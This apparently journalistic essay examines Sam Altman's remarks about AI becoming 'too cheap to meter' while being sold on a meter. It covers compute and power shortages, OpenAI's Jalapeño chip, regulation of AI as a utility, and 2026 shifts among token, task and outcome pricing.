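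Altman's answer about China also bears on who would sell metered AI. He compared deep learning, the method behind current AI, to a discovery in physics, and expected its basic principles to become so simple and well known that they "will fit on a T-shirt". Companies would then differ in things like operating knowledge, products and, above all, "who has the infrastructure and how much of it". If he is right, rivals will be able to copy the models, OpenAI can't count on secret methods to keep its prices up, and the first AI that is too cheap to meter could easily come from somebody else. He conceded that China already led in the cheapest inference for models about two generations old.

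### Power, chips and electricians

Stargate is OpenAI's plan to spend $500 billion on data centres by 2029. In March 2026 only its first site, in Abilene, Texas, was running, according to The Blaze. Altman said OpenAI was using the site to train what he hoped would be the best model in the world. He described a construction site with 10,000 people at work and extreme weather that had shut things down for a while. He did not discuss money, but Gizmodo reported that OpenAI had just backed out of a planned expansion in Texas because of financing trouble.

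When Ogunlesi asked whether he was optimistic about power, Altman said, "In the long term, I am," and listed gas, solar, fission and fusion. In the near term he was "hoping for a miracle" that would make models far more efficient per watt and give the industry time to build. He cited his claim of a 1,000-fold improvement as evidence that such gains happen. That figure is believable for some hard problems but not as a typical figure. He credited the improvement to the people who design models, chip software and data centres, and thought there was much more to gain because the industry was still "doing things in dumb ways".

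If AI did become 1,000 times more efficient in under two years and OpenAI was still short of compute, efficiency alone was not going to end the shortage. Either the gain applied to only a small part of the work, or customers had found new uses for nearly all the compute it freed. Altman seems to accept this, since he told a G20 event in North Carolina in September that much more infrastructure would be needed even with great gains in efficiency (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

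He also claimed that a trained model probably uses less energy than a person to solve a physics problem, if the comparison leaves out the model's training and the person's 22 years of growing up and education. This is plausible for easy problems. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so the 0.34 watt-hours of an average ChatGPT query would power it for about a minute. A model uses much more energy when it reasons at length, but a person also uses much more on a problem that takes all afternoon.

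OpenAI was also designing its own chip, for inference only. Altman said it would not necessarily be the fastest, but he wanted it to be the cheapest and the most efficient per watt. Efficiency matters because power limits how much OpenAI can sell, even though electricity makes up less than 8% of a data centre's cost on the earlier figures. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, wrote in August that OpenAI was short of power for its data centres, not money or floor space. A chip that does 1.9 times as much work per watt lets OpenAI sell 1.9 times as many tokens from the same site.

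The chip, named Jalapeño, turned out much as Altman described it. He expected the first ones within a few months, and OpenAI (2026) had samples running in its laboratory by 24 June. In tests that OpenAI published in August, it did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as comparison systems, a useful gain but a small one compared with 1,000-fold. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* identifies those systems as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300, and adds that the GB300 still did 20% to 25% more work per package.

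Altman was too optimistic about the schedule. He told the summit that the chips would be "deployed at scale by the end of this year". By August, OpenAI expected to have only a limited number of systems in place in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026), and TechRadar put volume production in 2027. In December, the company was still in talks about installing about 300 megawatts of the chips in a data centre it planned to lease, according to The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its 'Jalapeño' AI Chips in SB Energy*.

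Skilled tradespeople were also in short supply. That morning OpenAI had announced a partnership with North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), an alliance of 14 unions with more than 3 million members. Altman said people blamed delays on turbines, then transformers, then memory factories, but that all of these need skilled tradespeople to build them. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said in Axios' *OpenAI bets on union labor to scale AI infrastructure* (2026) that OpenAI would need 20% more tradespeople than existed to reach 10 gigawatts of compute by 2030.

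OpenAI contributed $1.5 million over five years, or $300,000 a year. The unions and their contractors already spend more than $2.5 billion a year on training, according to NABTU (2026), so the money will hardly change the number of electricians. The partnership also covers public policy and project approvals, and the unions' political support for new data centres may be worth far more to OpenAI than the training. Nine months earlier, in *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman had imagined robots building the data centres, but for now he needed human workers, and he promised them "incredible jobs".

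### Rising living standards and falling GDP

Near the end, Ogunlesi suggested that AI could make the economy immensely productive. Altman agreed but said that "the way we measure it is going to have to change". He could imagine a productivity boom in which quality of life kept rising while GDP, as economists now measure it, went "down and down" and deflation lasted a very long time.

GDP is the value of everything an economy produces, and it can fall in dollars while output rises. Suppose people buy 100 million hours of legal advice a year at $300 an hour, for a total of $30 billion. AI then cuts the price to $30, and they use three times as much. They now spend $9 billion, so this part of GDP has shrunk by $21 billion. At the old prices, though, the advice would be worth $90 billion. Economists normally report growth in real GDP, which corrects for price changes and would go up.

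Altman's scenario is therefore fairly straightforward for GDP in dollars. For real GDP to fall as well, statisticians would have to miss much of the improvement. They might miss it when, for instance, somebody stops paying an accountant and asks a free chatbot instead. The lawyer example also shows how OpenAI could grow in a shrinking economy. If the whole $9 billion goes to AI companies, their revenue rises sharply while lawyers lose $30 billion.

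Long deflation would be awkward for the people in the room, many of whom finance construction. Debts are fixed in dollars, so if prices fell 5% a year, the dollars a builder repaid after ten years would buy 67% more goods than when the builder borrowed them. Altman didn't raise this, but he said he did not know what it meant to live in a "forever deflationary world". He had sounded more cheerful about deflation at the January town hall, where, according to Tangermann's *Sam Altman Says AI Will Cause Massive Deflation*, he offered it as an answer to whether AI could close economic gaps.

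Three weeks after the summit, Fortune (2026) reported on a Deutsche Bank exercise and noted that AI was pushing some prices up in the short run by increasing demand for chips and electricity. A deflationary collapse remained unlikely even over five years. The data centres Altman wanted would add to GDP for as long as companies kept building them.

### Labour and capital

Altman then discussed who would have power in such an economy. He paraphrased a remark he had seen online that societies have spent centuries learning to manage scarcity, and that almost none of what they learned helps them manage abundance. He added that capitalism has depended on "somewhat of a power balance between labor and capital", and that this changes if it becomes hard in many jobs "to outwork a GPU", the type of chip that runs most AI.

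He did not spell out the reasoning, which is that workers can bargain because their employer needs them. If a chip can do the same job, no employer will pay a person more than the chip costs. Altman had forecast in January that AI would soon do a programmer's work for 8 to 80 cents a day, and nobody can live on that. Programmers would have to find work that AI could not do, and the income from their old jobs would go to customers, through lower prices, and to the owners of models and data centres.

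People who read, write and code for a living lose bargaining power first. Skilled tradespeople should gain it for as long as they are in short supply, and Altman had just told the same audience that every project was waiting for them.

Altman did not repeat his 2021 proposal to tax companies and land. He said he didn't think anyone knew what to do, and that if there were an easy answer everybody could accept, "we'd have done it by now". He said he was not a "long-term jobs doomer" or a pessimist about capitalism, and he expected people to find new things to do. But he thought the next few years would be "a painful adjustment", with some very uncomfortable debates.

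Ogunlesi closed by proposing that they both come back in five years to see how things had gone. Altman replied, "Deal," but they did not agree on what they would check. If the price of a given level of AI falls even fivefold a year, it will be about 3,000 times lower by then.

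## Whether AI sold on a meter can be too cheap to meter

Altman's two statements contradict each other if "too cheap to meter" means no billing by quantity and both statements cover the same uses of AI, customers and period. OpenAI would then be working towards a world where nobody bills for intelligence by quantity, while expecting to sell it by quantity in that world. Both statements can be true only if at least one of those conditions is false.

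### Four ways to reconcile the statements

The simplest way to reconcile the phrase with metered pricing is to take it to mean *very cheap*. Altman used it this way in July 2024, when he announced GPT-4o mini with the phrase and a price per token. This reading also fits his hope that AI will be something a future generation "doesn't think about", since people can ignore a meter if the bill is small enough. But he also told the summit that models may run "only when you need them if you want to pay less", and customers who switch AI off to save money are still thinking about the bill.

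The size of each person's bill depends on how many people share the total. OpenAI projects sales of $200 billion by 2030, according to a January letter to Altman from Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). That is about $2 a month for each person alive, which few people in rich countries would notice, but about $18.50 a month for each of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users.

AI might also become free for small uses while large jobs stay on the meter. Electricity already works this way in a café that lets customers charge their phones. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a phone takes about 0.15 cents' worth, so nobody counts it, but an electric car might take $6 worth, and the café would want to be paid. By the metering test, the same company can sensibly sell chat for a flat fee and agents by the run. This is compatible with Altman's range of customers, from people who run a small model now and then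 to companies that spend billions on one problem. However, he made no exception for small uses when he said people would buy intelligence on a meter. A seller that gives away only small amounts also has to count them to enforce the limit.

The line between small and large jobs would keep moving. If the price of a given level of AI falls fivefold a year, a job that costs $100 now will cost 80 cents in three years. If it falls 13-fold a year, the job will cost about 5 cents. Most of what AI could do in March 2026 might therefore become too cheap to meter within a few years, while the best models available by then remained metered.

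*Businesses and advertisers could also pay for everybody else.* Altman mentioned advertising and "abundance of intelligence" in the same answer, though he didn't say that metered sales would fund free use. For chat, the cost looks manageable. At the earlier rough estimate of 22 cents a month for 500 questions, OpenAI could serve the 850 million or so people without a subscription for about $2.2 billion a year, excluding training. That is 11% of the $20 billion in annualised revenue that Warren gives for 2025. If each of those people also ran an agent that made 10,000 calls a day, the agents would cost about $1.4 trillion a year at the same rate, more than advertising could plausibly cover.

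This arrangement removes the meter for most people, but not because AI is cheap. Broadcast television was free to watch for decades, though the programmes were expensive to make. Gazetteer SF's *There's no free lunch* (2026) objects to the AI industry's talk of limitless abundance because "someone always has to pay".

Competition may also decide whether OpenAI can charge for AI by use. *AI Loops 101 (Part 4). Too Numerous to Meter* (Parekh, 2026) describes how the online service CompuServe charged by use and lost to AOL's flat rate. Parekh, who helped take CompuServe public in 1996, thinks Google is in AOL's position in AI for now. A rival with a large advertising business can afford to give away what OpenAI hopes to meter, although without enough capacity it risks overload, as AOL's busy signals showed.

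Finally, *Altman could mean that abundance is the aim and the meter is how the business works until then*. This would remove the contradiction, but it fits his words badly. He introduced the meter with "we see a future where", so he was not describing a temporary arrangement. One could place the meter in the near future and abundance in the distant future, but Altman gave no dates. This reading also makes the aim impossible to refute, because a defender can always say it is too early to judge.

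| Reading | Fit with Altman's words | No billing by quantity | Bill too small to notice | No rationing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The phrase means very cheap | Good, except for the largest jobs | No | Yes, for light users | If supply keeps up |
| Small uses free, large jobs metered | Fair | For small uses | For small uses | Not if free use has limits |
| Businesses and advertisers pay | Good on advertising | For free users | For free users | Not if free use has limits |
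| Abundance later, meter until then | Poor | Eventually | Eventually | Eventually |

The first two readings together probably come closest to what Altman meant. Right after mentioning the meter, he spoke of the need to "flood the market", and a seller who charges by use and has plenty of spare capacity doesn't need queues or caps. He was promising a plentiful supply at a low price, which is a coherent aim, though "too cheap to meter" is a poor name for it.

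Strauss told reporters in 1954 that water was already too cheap to meter, while Altman gave it as an example of something people buy on a meter. Both were right about New York in their own time, because the city installed meters later, when it ran short of spare supply. Altman hopes for the opposite change with AI, but OpenAI, which he described as "always being capacity constrained", has less spare supply than New York had in 1954.

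### What the critics objected to

Many people online probably never heard the part of Altman's remarks about cheapness. An X post of 12 March quoted only his sentence about selling AI on a meter, and The Poke's *Ultra tech bro Sam Altman wants to put all 'intelligence'* (2026) collected hostile replies to it. The clip spread again after a 25 May post quoted the same sentence in capitals. In June, IBTimes UK's *BlackRock Summit Bombshell* reported that people would buy intelligence by the unit "rather than through subscriptions", which Altman had not said.

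One reply in The Poke's collection imagined Altman saying "We stole all your knowledge and art" and announcing that OpenAI would now meter it and sell it back. Tom's Guide points out more soberly that developers trained many models on books, articles, forum posts and creative work from the internet without directly paying the millions of people who produced them.

The best reply is that anyone can still read the knowledge, and that OpenAI is charging for running the model, which costs money. Textbook authors also learn from other people's work and charge for the result. This answers the complaint about charging but not the one about compensation, because a model can compete with the writers and artists whose work went into it. Neither complaint has much to do with meters, though, since people who feel robbed would have the same grievance if OpenAI charged a flat fee.

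Tom's Guide also asks whether premium AI will widen the gap between those who can afford it and those who can't. The Blaze stressed Altman's remark that scarce AI "goes to rich people". Building more data centres would lower the price but would not give everyone the same AI. Using the best model has been getting more expensive, while older levels of performance get cheaper, so rich customers could have better AI even without a shortage. This weakens the comparison with electricity, which is the same quality for rich and poor households.

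Another worry in the same article is that schools, workplaces and governments will come to depend on systems that a few corporations own. Customers can limit that risk by using open-weight models, which they can run on their own or rented hardware. This works best for jobs that don't need the newest model.

### Whether "utility" was a hint at public subsidy

Gizmodo read "utility" as a tacit acknowledgement that the government would have to subsidise AI "the way other utilities are". OpenAI had given people reason to suspect this four months earlier.

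On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would allow companies to finance data centre chips. The interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, and she replied, "Exactly." According to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*, she said a backstop "can really drop the cost of the financing". Altman had similarly said in a separate appearance that AI's economic impact would be so large that the government "ends up as the insurer of last resort".

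Friar retracted her remark within hours. ITPro's *Governments should not pick winners or losers* quotes her as saying that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point" that government and the private sector both had to help build industrial capacity. Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI did "not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers", according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn't Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). He added that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, also ruled out a federal bailout.

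Warren's letter explains why these denials did not settle the matter. On 27 October, OpenAI had asked the White House science office to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centres. It also suggested grants, loans or loan guarantees for American manufacturers, including makers of the grid equipment that data centres need. Altman's denial covered only guarantees for OpenAI's own data centres, so it did not rule out any of this support. Warren points out that OpenAI would benefit substantially from support for the whole industry.

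A guarantee would be worth less to OpenAI than the tax credit. The owners of the illustrative $40 billion data centre must collect about $10.6 billion a year for five years to earn a 10% return. If a guarantee halved the return that investors demanded, the yearly charge would fall by $1.3 billion, or 12%. A 35% credit on the full cost would cut it by $3.7 billion. Cheap finance matters much more for a reactor because its owners repay the construction cost over 40 years. The same change in the return nearly halves that cost per kilowatt-hour.

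OpenAI did want public help with the cost of building, but Altman's use of "utility" in March is weak evidence that he was asking for it again. Utilities don't necessarily depend on subsidies. Georgia Power's customers paid for much of its share of the Vogtle reactors through their electricity bills. A regulated utility's main advantage is that regulators generally let it recover reasonable costs from customers who can't go elsewhere, which reassures lenders much as a guarantee would. Altman didn't ask for that arrangement either, and OpenAI's customers can leave.

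### Household electricity bills

Altman acknowledged a more immediate grievance at the summit, saying that AI was "not very popular in the US" and that data centres were "getting blamed for electricity price hikes". He didn't say whether they deserved the blame. Gizmodo thought they did, but noted that AI companies were starting to agree to pay.

*Gridlocked* (2026), by Groundwork Collaborative, an advocacy group that favours public power, says American households are paying for the grid that data centres need. Retail energy bills had risen nearly 40% since 2020, and utilities asked regulators for a record $31 billion in rate increases in 2025. These figures don't measure AI's effect, since consumer prices in general also rose a lot after 2020 and utilities raise rates for other reasons, such as replacing old lines.

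A data centre can raise or lower household bills. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so its fixed cost is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre then buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If the existing plants and wires can supply it, the fixed cost falls to 8.3 cents, and a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month saves $15 a month. If the utility has to spend another $400 million a year on plants and wires and spreads the cost over all its customers, the fixed cost rises to 11.7 cents and the household pays $15 a month more. The regulator can prevent this increase by charging the data centre the whole $400 million.

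The argument is mostly about who pays for new power capacity. By late November 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill on data centres' power costs, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Jennifer McClellan Brings Data Center and Telecom Policy* (2026). Public Utilities Fortnightly's *The AI Boom and Regulatory Compact Limits* predicts that AI companies will lobby hard over how utilities set rates. If AI ends up costing about as much as its electricity, as Altman predicts, the cost of the grid will limit how cheap AI can get.

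### Whether intelligence comes in amounts

Brock (2026) argues in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* that nobody has ever shown that intelligence comes in amounts. Brock is criticizing the claim in Altman's *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources behind it, but the argument applies equally to selling intelligence by the unit, since a meter needs something to count.

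It relies on a definition by the psychologist Joel Michell, who held that the amounts of a true quantity can be put in order and added together. Length qualifies, because two one-metre planks laid end to end measure two metres. IQ doesn't qualify, because a score gives a person's distance from the average of a reference group, so somebody who scores 140 doesn't have twice the intelligence of somebody who scores 70. Brock compares IQ to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by their ability to scratch one another. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

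OpenAI's charter avoids the problem by defining artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Economic value can be measured in money, but Brock objects that it depends on what buyers want. For example, a translator does not become less intelligent when machine translation lowers her rates.

The reply Brock takes most seriously comes from Charles Spearman, who found in 1904 that children who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He inferred that a common function underlies all intellectual activity. That is a good reason to rank people, and perhaps models, on a single scale, but it doesn't show that the steps on the scale are equal or that two weak minds together can match a strong one.

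OpenAI can still bill by the token, because tokens add up, just as a lawyer can bill by the hour without measuring how clever the lawyer is. The studies of falling prices also still hold, because they measure the cost of reaching the same score on the same test. But Brock's argument weakens Altman's July 2025 claim that the cost of "each unit of intelligence" had fallen more than tenfold a year, as well as the comparison with electricity. A thousand kilowatt-hours do the same work whichever plant they come from, but a thousand answers from a weak model may not solve a problem that a strong one solves in one attempt.

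### What utility status would mean in law

Selling by the unit does not make a company a public utility. Petrol stations sell by the gallon and set their own prices. The Bell System was a regulated utility, yet most of its residential customers paid a flat fee for local calls.

In the United States, a state commission typically decides how much revenue a private electric utility may collect:

allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + allowed return × capital invested

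The commission then approves prices that should bring in that amount. The utility has to serve everyone in its territory on the approved terms, and in return it usually has the territory to itself. It must give notice before cutting off a customer who hasn't paid, and many states forbid disconnection in dangerously cold weather. OpenAI has no comparable duties. It can change its prices, turn customers away and close accounts, subject to its contracts and general law. Gizmodo's nightmare of somebody who can't pay their "intelligence bill" therefore fits an ordinary company with a meter better than it fits a utility. The free version of ChatGPT makes the problem less serious, but not for somebody whose livelihood depends on agents.

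Sitaraman (2026), in *AI as a Public Utility*, starts from Altman's remark and explains that American law never had a mechanical test for which businesses count as public utilities. The category has included railways, banks, grain elevators and blacksmiths who shoed horses. These businesses tended to provide services that other activities depend on, in markets where competition works badly. AI clearly provides such a service, but people disagree about whether competition works badly in its market.

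Economists call an industry a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two. By the earlier rough figures, a model costs $400 million to train and 0.044 cents per query to run. One firm could answer a trillion queries for $840 million. Two firms that each trained a model would spend $1.24 billion between them, so by this definition AI is a natural monopoly. But training the second model adds only 0.04 cents to the cost of each query, and customers could easily save more than that if the two firms competed on price.

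In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) divide the AI industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Applications are booming, but a few firms dominate important parts of chip production, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the cloud. They argue that unregulated firms in this position can overcharge, favour their own products and gain political influence, and that open-source models are only an imperfect substitute for other competition.

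They also answer the objection that AI changes too fast to regulate. They say the structure of the industry is fairly stable even though the technology moves quickly, and that waiting gives the largest companies time to entrench themselves. This is persuasive for rules about who may buy, but less so for price controls. If the price of a given level of AI falls between 5-fold and 13-fold a year, a price that was fair in January will be at least five times too high by the following January. The formula for allowed revenue also rewards capital spending, and Groundwork Collaborative complains that it already leads electric utilities to build inefficiently. The same formula would give OpenAI, which wants to flood the market, another reason to build.

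Rules against discrimination seem more promising. In the nineteenth century, Standard Oil secretly got railway rebates of up to 50% while farmers and small businesses paid full price, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why the Cloud Should Be a Public Utility*. Regulators eventually stopped this by making rates public. Vanderbilt Law School's *New VPA Report Recommends Net Neutrality for AI* describes a similar dispute in AI, in which Anthropic cut off the coding company Windsurf from its Claude model after reports that OpenAI might buy the company. The proposed rule would forbid unreasonable differences in access, speed, cost and quality between similar customers. It might also affect the big Indian companies that wanted to reserve OpenAI's capacity, if smaller buyers could demand the same terms. The best argument against it is that a developer may have good reasons not to supply a direct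 rival, and would have to defend each refusal.

Support for treating AI as a utility comes from several directions. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) argues from the left that the large models resemble electric infrastructure. In *Are AI companies and digital platforms etc new utilities?*, Bryson (2026) argues that they are, and that since about 1980 nobody has had both the motivation and the capacity to keep regulating new utilities as they emerged. Senator Bernie Sanders and President Trump both want the government to take stakes in AI companies, according to The Sun Daily's *Will AI become a public utility?* (2026). Public ownership differs from regulation and could work against it, because a government with shares in OpenAI would profit from high prices.

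Altman told the summit that companies like his were moving into "a sort of critical infrastructure role" and that society must agree on the rules. He meant limits on how people use AI, and didn't offer to let others set its price.

### Nuclear power and AI

Strauss and Altman were both promoting the technology they made promises about, Strauss as the head of a government agency and Altman as the head of a company that sells it. The utilities of the 1950s could disown Strauss's prediction because they hadn't made it, but OpenAI will find it harder to disown a prediction made by its own chief executive.

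For both nuclear power and AI, most of the money goes on construction. By January 2026 OpenAI had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion over eight years, by Warren's count, enough to pay for 45 expansions the size of Vogtle's. On the earlier rough figures, the owners of a one-gigawatt data centre must collect $10.6 billion a year, compared with about $1.4 billion for a gigawatt of reactors at Vogtle. The data centre costs more to build, and its owners have only about five years to recover the money. On fixed costs alone, AI is less likely than nuclear power to become too cheap to meter.

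But a data centre can produce more every year from the same power supply. A reactor that already runs 90% of the time can raise its output by at most about a ninth, unless its owners make it more powerful. By one estimate, better software and model design cut the cost of answering the same science questions by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a data centre could give roughly 27 times as many answers of the same quality after three years, and the fixed cost per answer would fall to about a twenty-seventh. This is the main reason AI prices have fallen steeply while American reactors have become more expensive.

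Early cost declines do not guarantee later ones, since reactor costs also fell during the 1950s and 1960s before they rose. The evidence for AI is stronger in one respect, because customers have already bought tokens at the lower prices, whereas utilities ordered reactors based on estimates. But investors may still be covering part of the cost of those tokens.

Demand for AI also differs from demand for electricity. Households had no new uses for nuclear power because it does the same things as power from coal. AI customers take on bigger jobs and move to better models as prices fall. Electricity stayed metered largely because power plants were expensive, but AI could stay metered even if Altman is right about the price of each answer, as long as customers want more answers than the data centres can supply.

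## Customers' bills and changes in AI pricing, April to December 2026

By June 2026, OpenAI's business customers were complaining about their bills. On 2 June Altman told some of them at Intelligence at Work, an OpenAI event for companies, that cost had never come up at the start of the year but had become "all of a sudden, a huge issue". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman admits AI token costs* reports that he kept hearing "My company spent my entire 2026 budget in Q1", followed by a request to make the models more efficient. Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* adds that cost had become the second most common concern customers raised with him, after making AI simpler to work with.

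Uber's engineering team used up its annual AI budget in four months, according to 赵 in *AI成本从"无人在意"到"巨大问题"，Altman公开承认行业烧钱危机*. At that rate, it would have spent three times what it planned for the year. Some of its engineers had been spending between $150 and $2,000 a month, and the company then set a hard limit on tokens. Even $2,000 is a small part of what an engineer costs to employ each month, so the money may have been well spent. The overrun probably happened because Uber had not expected use to grow so fast.

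Altman also said that about six and a half years earlier, the heaviest user at OpenAI used 100,000 tokens a month, which was now the average for people worldwide. The heaviest user at OpenAI now used about 100 billion. He said that, to his "embarrassment", somebody outside the company used even more.

Tom's Hardware reports that Peter Steinberger, creator of the AI agent OpenClaw, and his team used 603 billion tokens in a month for $1.3 million, or about $2.16 per million tokens. As a rough estimate from that one bill, 100 billion tokens a month would cost about $216,000, and the average person's 100,000 would cost about 22 cents.

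### Employees who never see the meter

The companies paid for each token, at no cost to the employees who used them. By the metering test, an employee who pays nothing keeps making requests until one more is worth nothing to her, whatever it costs her employer. Some companies made this worse by ranking employees by token use, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing". Tom's Hardware reports that Amazon employees admitted to giving agents unnecessary tasks to keep their place on the leaderboard, which 赵 says Amazon later shut down.

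On 1 June, the day before the business event, Altman told CNBC (2026) that wasted spending was the fairest criticism of AI at the time. He expected companies to match their spending to results much better in "another year or two". During the interview, at a data centre building site in Saline, Michigan, David Faber asked whether token prices were still falling. Altman said they were, but "not as fast as the desire to use those tokens" was rising. If so, total spending rises even as prices fall. Customers were complaining about this rise in spending, though it reassures people who finance data centres.

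Altman told the business audience that he wanted them to "never worry" about whether AI was good and affordable. He also told them to get ready for "constant running proactive AI", which works in the background without waiting for a request and so would add to the bill all day.

Microsoft also made major changes to the pricing of GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant. Blogshop's *Is This The Dawn Of The Tokenpocalypse?* cites a Reddit user who said people at their company were calling the changes the "Tokenpocalypse". The article predicts similar price increases and tighter limits for other AI products, because AI companies planning to go public will face awkward questions about profits. OpenAI and Anthropic both changed their prices and usage limits as newer reasoning models used far more tokens on long tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). Under a flat fee, the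 seller has to cover the cost of those extra tokens.

### A shortage that lasts as long as AI improves

In an interview at Stanford, Altman called the shortage of compute huge. He said a lot of new hardware was on the way, but he thought demand might grow faster. He said one person might eventually run ten or even a hundred agents at once. He expected the shortage to continue, in some sense, for as long as AI kept improving. 李 published a Chinese translation of the interview in *奥特曼：廉价Token重塑创业规则*.

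This view is less optimistic than his March remarks, when he wanted to "flood the market" so that nobody would have to go without. If demand always exceeds supply, somebody will always have to decide who gets the tokens, though the price of any particular answer could still fall a long way. Altman told the students that in their place he would work on making inference cheaper and more plentiful.

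Altman again compared AI to electricity and imagined an "OpenAI subscription" that would connect a person's devices and run agents in the background. OpenAI could hardly sell that for a flat fee unless it capped use or charged extra above some limit. He also pointed out that early power companies sold people light at night rather than "electricity", which meant little to customers.

### Paying for results

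Bret Taylor, the chairman of OpenAI's board, thinks AI companies should charge by outcome, meaning that the customer pays only when the software achieves a result. On 10 March, the day before the BlackRock summit, he argued in Cheeky Pint's *Bret Taylor of Sierra on AI agents, outcome-based pricing* (2026) that software companies would come to charge this way. In July he predicted that within 12 months corporate IT departments would be concentrating on uses specific to their industry and on pricing by outcome (Chang, 2026, *OpenAI chair says enterprise AI will shift from token costs to outcomes*). He expected them to stop watching token costs closely because outside firms were already automating that work.

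Taylor has an interest here, as a co-founder of Sierra, which sells AI agents to businesses. But OpenAI has started, on a small scale, to do what he recommends. The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reports that some major customers can choose to pay only when the AI completes a task, such as handling a customer support request. Salesforce and other companies are trying similar arrangements.

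On 30 July, three weeks after launching its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI cut the price of the smallest, Luna, by 80%. *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, lists the old and new prices. Luna fell from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens and from $6 to $1.20 per million output tokens. The mid-range model, Terra, became 20% cheaper, and the most powerful, Sol, stayed at $5 for input and $30 for output.

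Axios notes that price cuts often come months after a model's launch, so three weeks was unusually fast. OpenAI said it had found more efficient ways to run Luna and Terra. Axios also mentions competition from cheap Chinese open-weight models and customers who had recently begun to care much more about price. These explanations are compatible, because efficiency lowers the seller's costs and competition gives it a reason to pass the savings on.

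Sol now cost 25 times as much as Luna per token, so a customer could save far more by moving routine work to the smaller model than by waiting for the next price cut. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, gave much the same advice in a post quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI cuts price of GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra*, saying customers should ask "how much intelligence the outcome demands". Monthly subscribers to ChatGPT or Codex did not benefit directly from the cut, because OpenAI left subscription prices and usage quotas unchanged.

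The price of OpenAI's best model then rose in early September, when GPT-6 Astra launched at $10 for input and $50 for output. According to Eastmoney's *OpenAI上调GPT6 Astra的API定价* (2026), this was double the input price of GPT-5.6 Sol and two thirds more than its output price. At the end of the month, OpenAI changed its pricing tiers and introduced a tool called dots. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI's new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck*, considered the tiers more revealing than the tool and noted that always-on assistants would be costly for OpenAI to offer.

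### Customers who wanted to keep the meter

Altman returned to the subject in an interview with John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, published on 29 October. Cheeky Pint (2026), in *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, labels the final minutes "Token pricing is fake". According to a Chinese edition of the interview, Huxiu's *山姆·奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), Altman strongly disliked billing by the token, and OpenAI had planned to charge a single price for a whole task instead, starting with its next generation of models. Customers objected strongly because they did not want an opaque price. They preferred to pay by the token even if the model padded its answers and cost them more.

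In a hypothetical case, a company sends 1,000 customer queries to an AI agent, which uses 100,000 tokens on each and resolves 70% of them. The seller could charge $2 per million tokens, 30 cents for each query the agent handles, or 50 cents for each one it resolves.

| What happens | Bill by token | Bill by task | Bill by outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | $200 | $300 | $350 |
| Queries need twice as many tokens | $400 | $300 | $350 |
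| The agent resolves only 30% | $200 | $300 | $150 |
| A new model needs half as many tokens | $100 | $300 | $350 |

Under token pricing, the buyer bears nearly all the risk. She pays double if the queries are hard, and she still pays when the agent fails. Task pricing moves the risk of hard queries to the seller, and outcome pricing moves both risks, which is why the seller in the example charges more on average under those two schemes.

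But in return for the risk, the token customer's bill halves when a better model needs half as many tokens, while with the other two units the seller keeps the saving until a competitor forces it to cut the price. That saving is worth a lot, because the cost of a given result has been falling severalfold a year. Token prices are also easy to compare between companies, whereas a customer quoted $300 for a task can't tell whether the task is hard or the seller's margin is large.

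Altman's dislike of tokens is reasonable too. A company that charges by the token earns more when its model is wordy, and only competition and the shortage of chips give it a reason to keep the model brief. Tokens are also a poor guide to the amount of work. In *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, Willison (2026) describes using several effort settings to have one of OpenAI's models draw a pelican riding a bicycle. The drawing cost 11.55 cents at the "high" setting and 88.71 cents at "max", although the price per token was the same.

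Pricing by task is difficult because tasks vary so much in size. "Fix this bug" can mean a minute's work or a week's, so a seller with one price has to set it high or turn away the hard cases. Pricing by outcome requires the buyer and seller to agree on whether the AI succeeded, which can be difficult because a caller who gives up in frustration can look a lot like one whose problem the agent solved.

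When the venture capital firm a16z asked 50 technical buyers of AI which pricing unit they preferred, 27 chose credits tied to recognisable work, such as a small bug fix or a contract review, and 14 chose tokens. a16z was writing about applications built on top of models, whereas many of OpenAI's customers buy access to the models themselves, which may explain why the result seems to contradict what Altman heard. a16z advises companies that sell model access to charge by the token, which supports the view of OpenAI's customers. The survey is small, and a16z invests in companies that would benefit if buyers stopped comparing their products with raw tokens.

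Sellers can also lose money on credits. According to a16z, the sales software company Clay mispriced its credits for one group of customers in 2022 and served them at a loss for years. Clay now charges fixed prices where its costs are predictable and passes on the token cost of expensive reasoning models without a markup.

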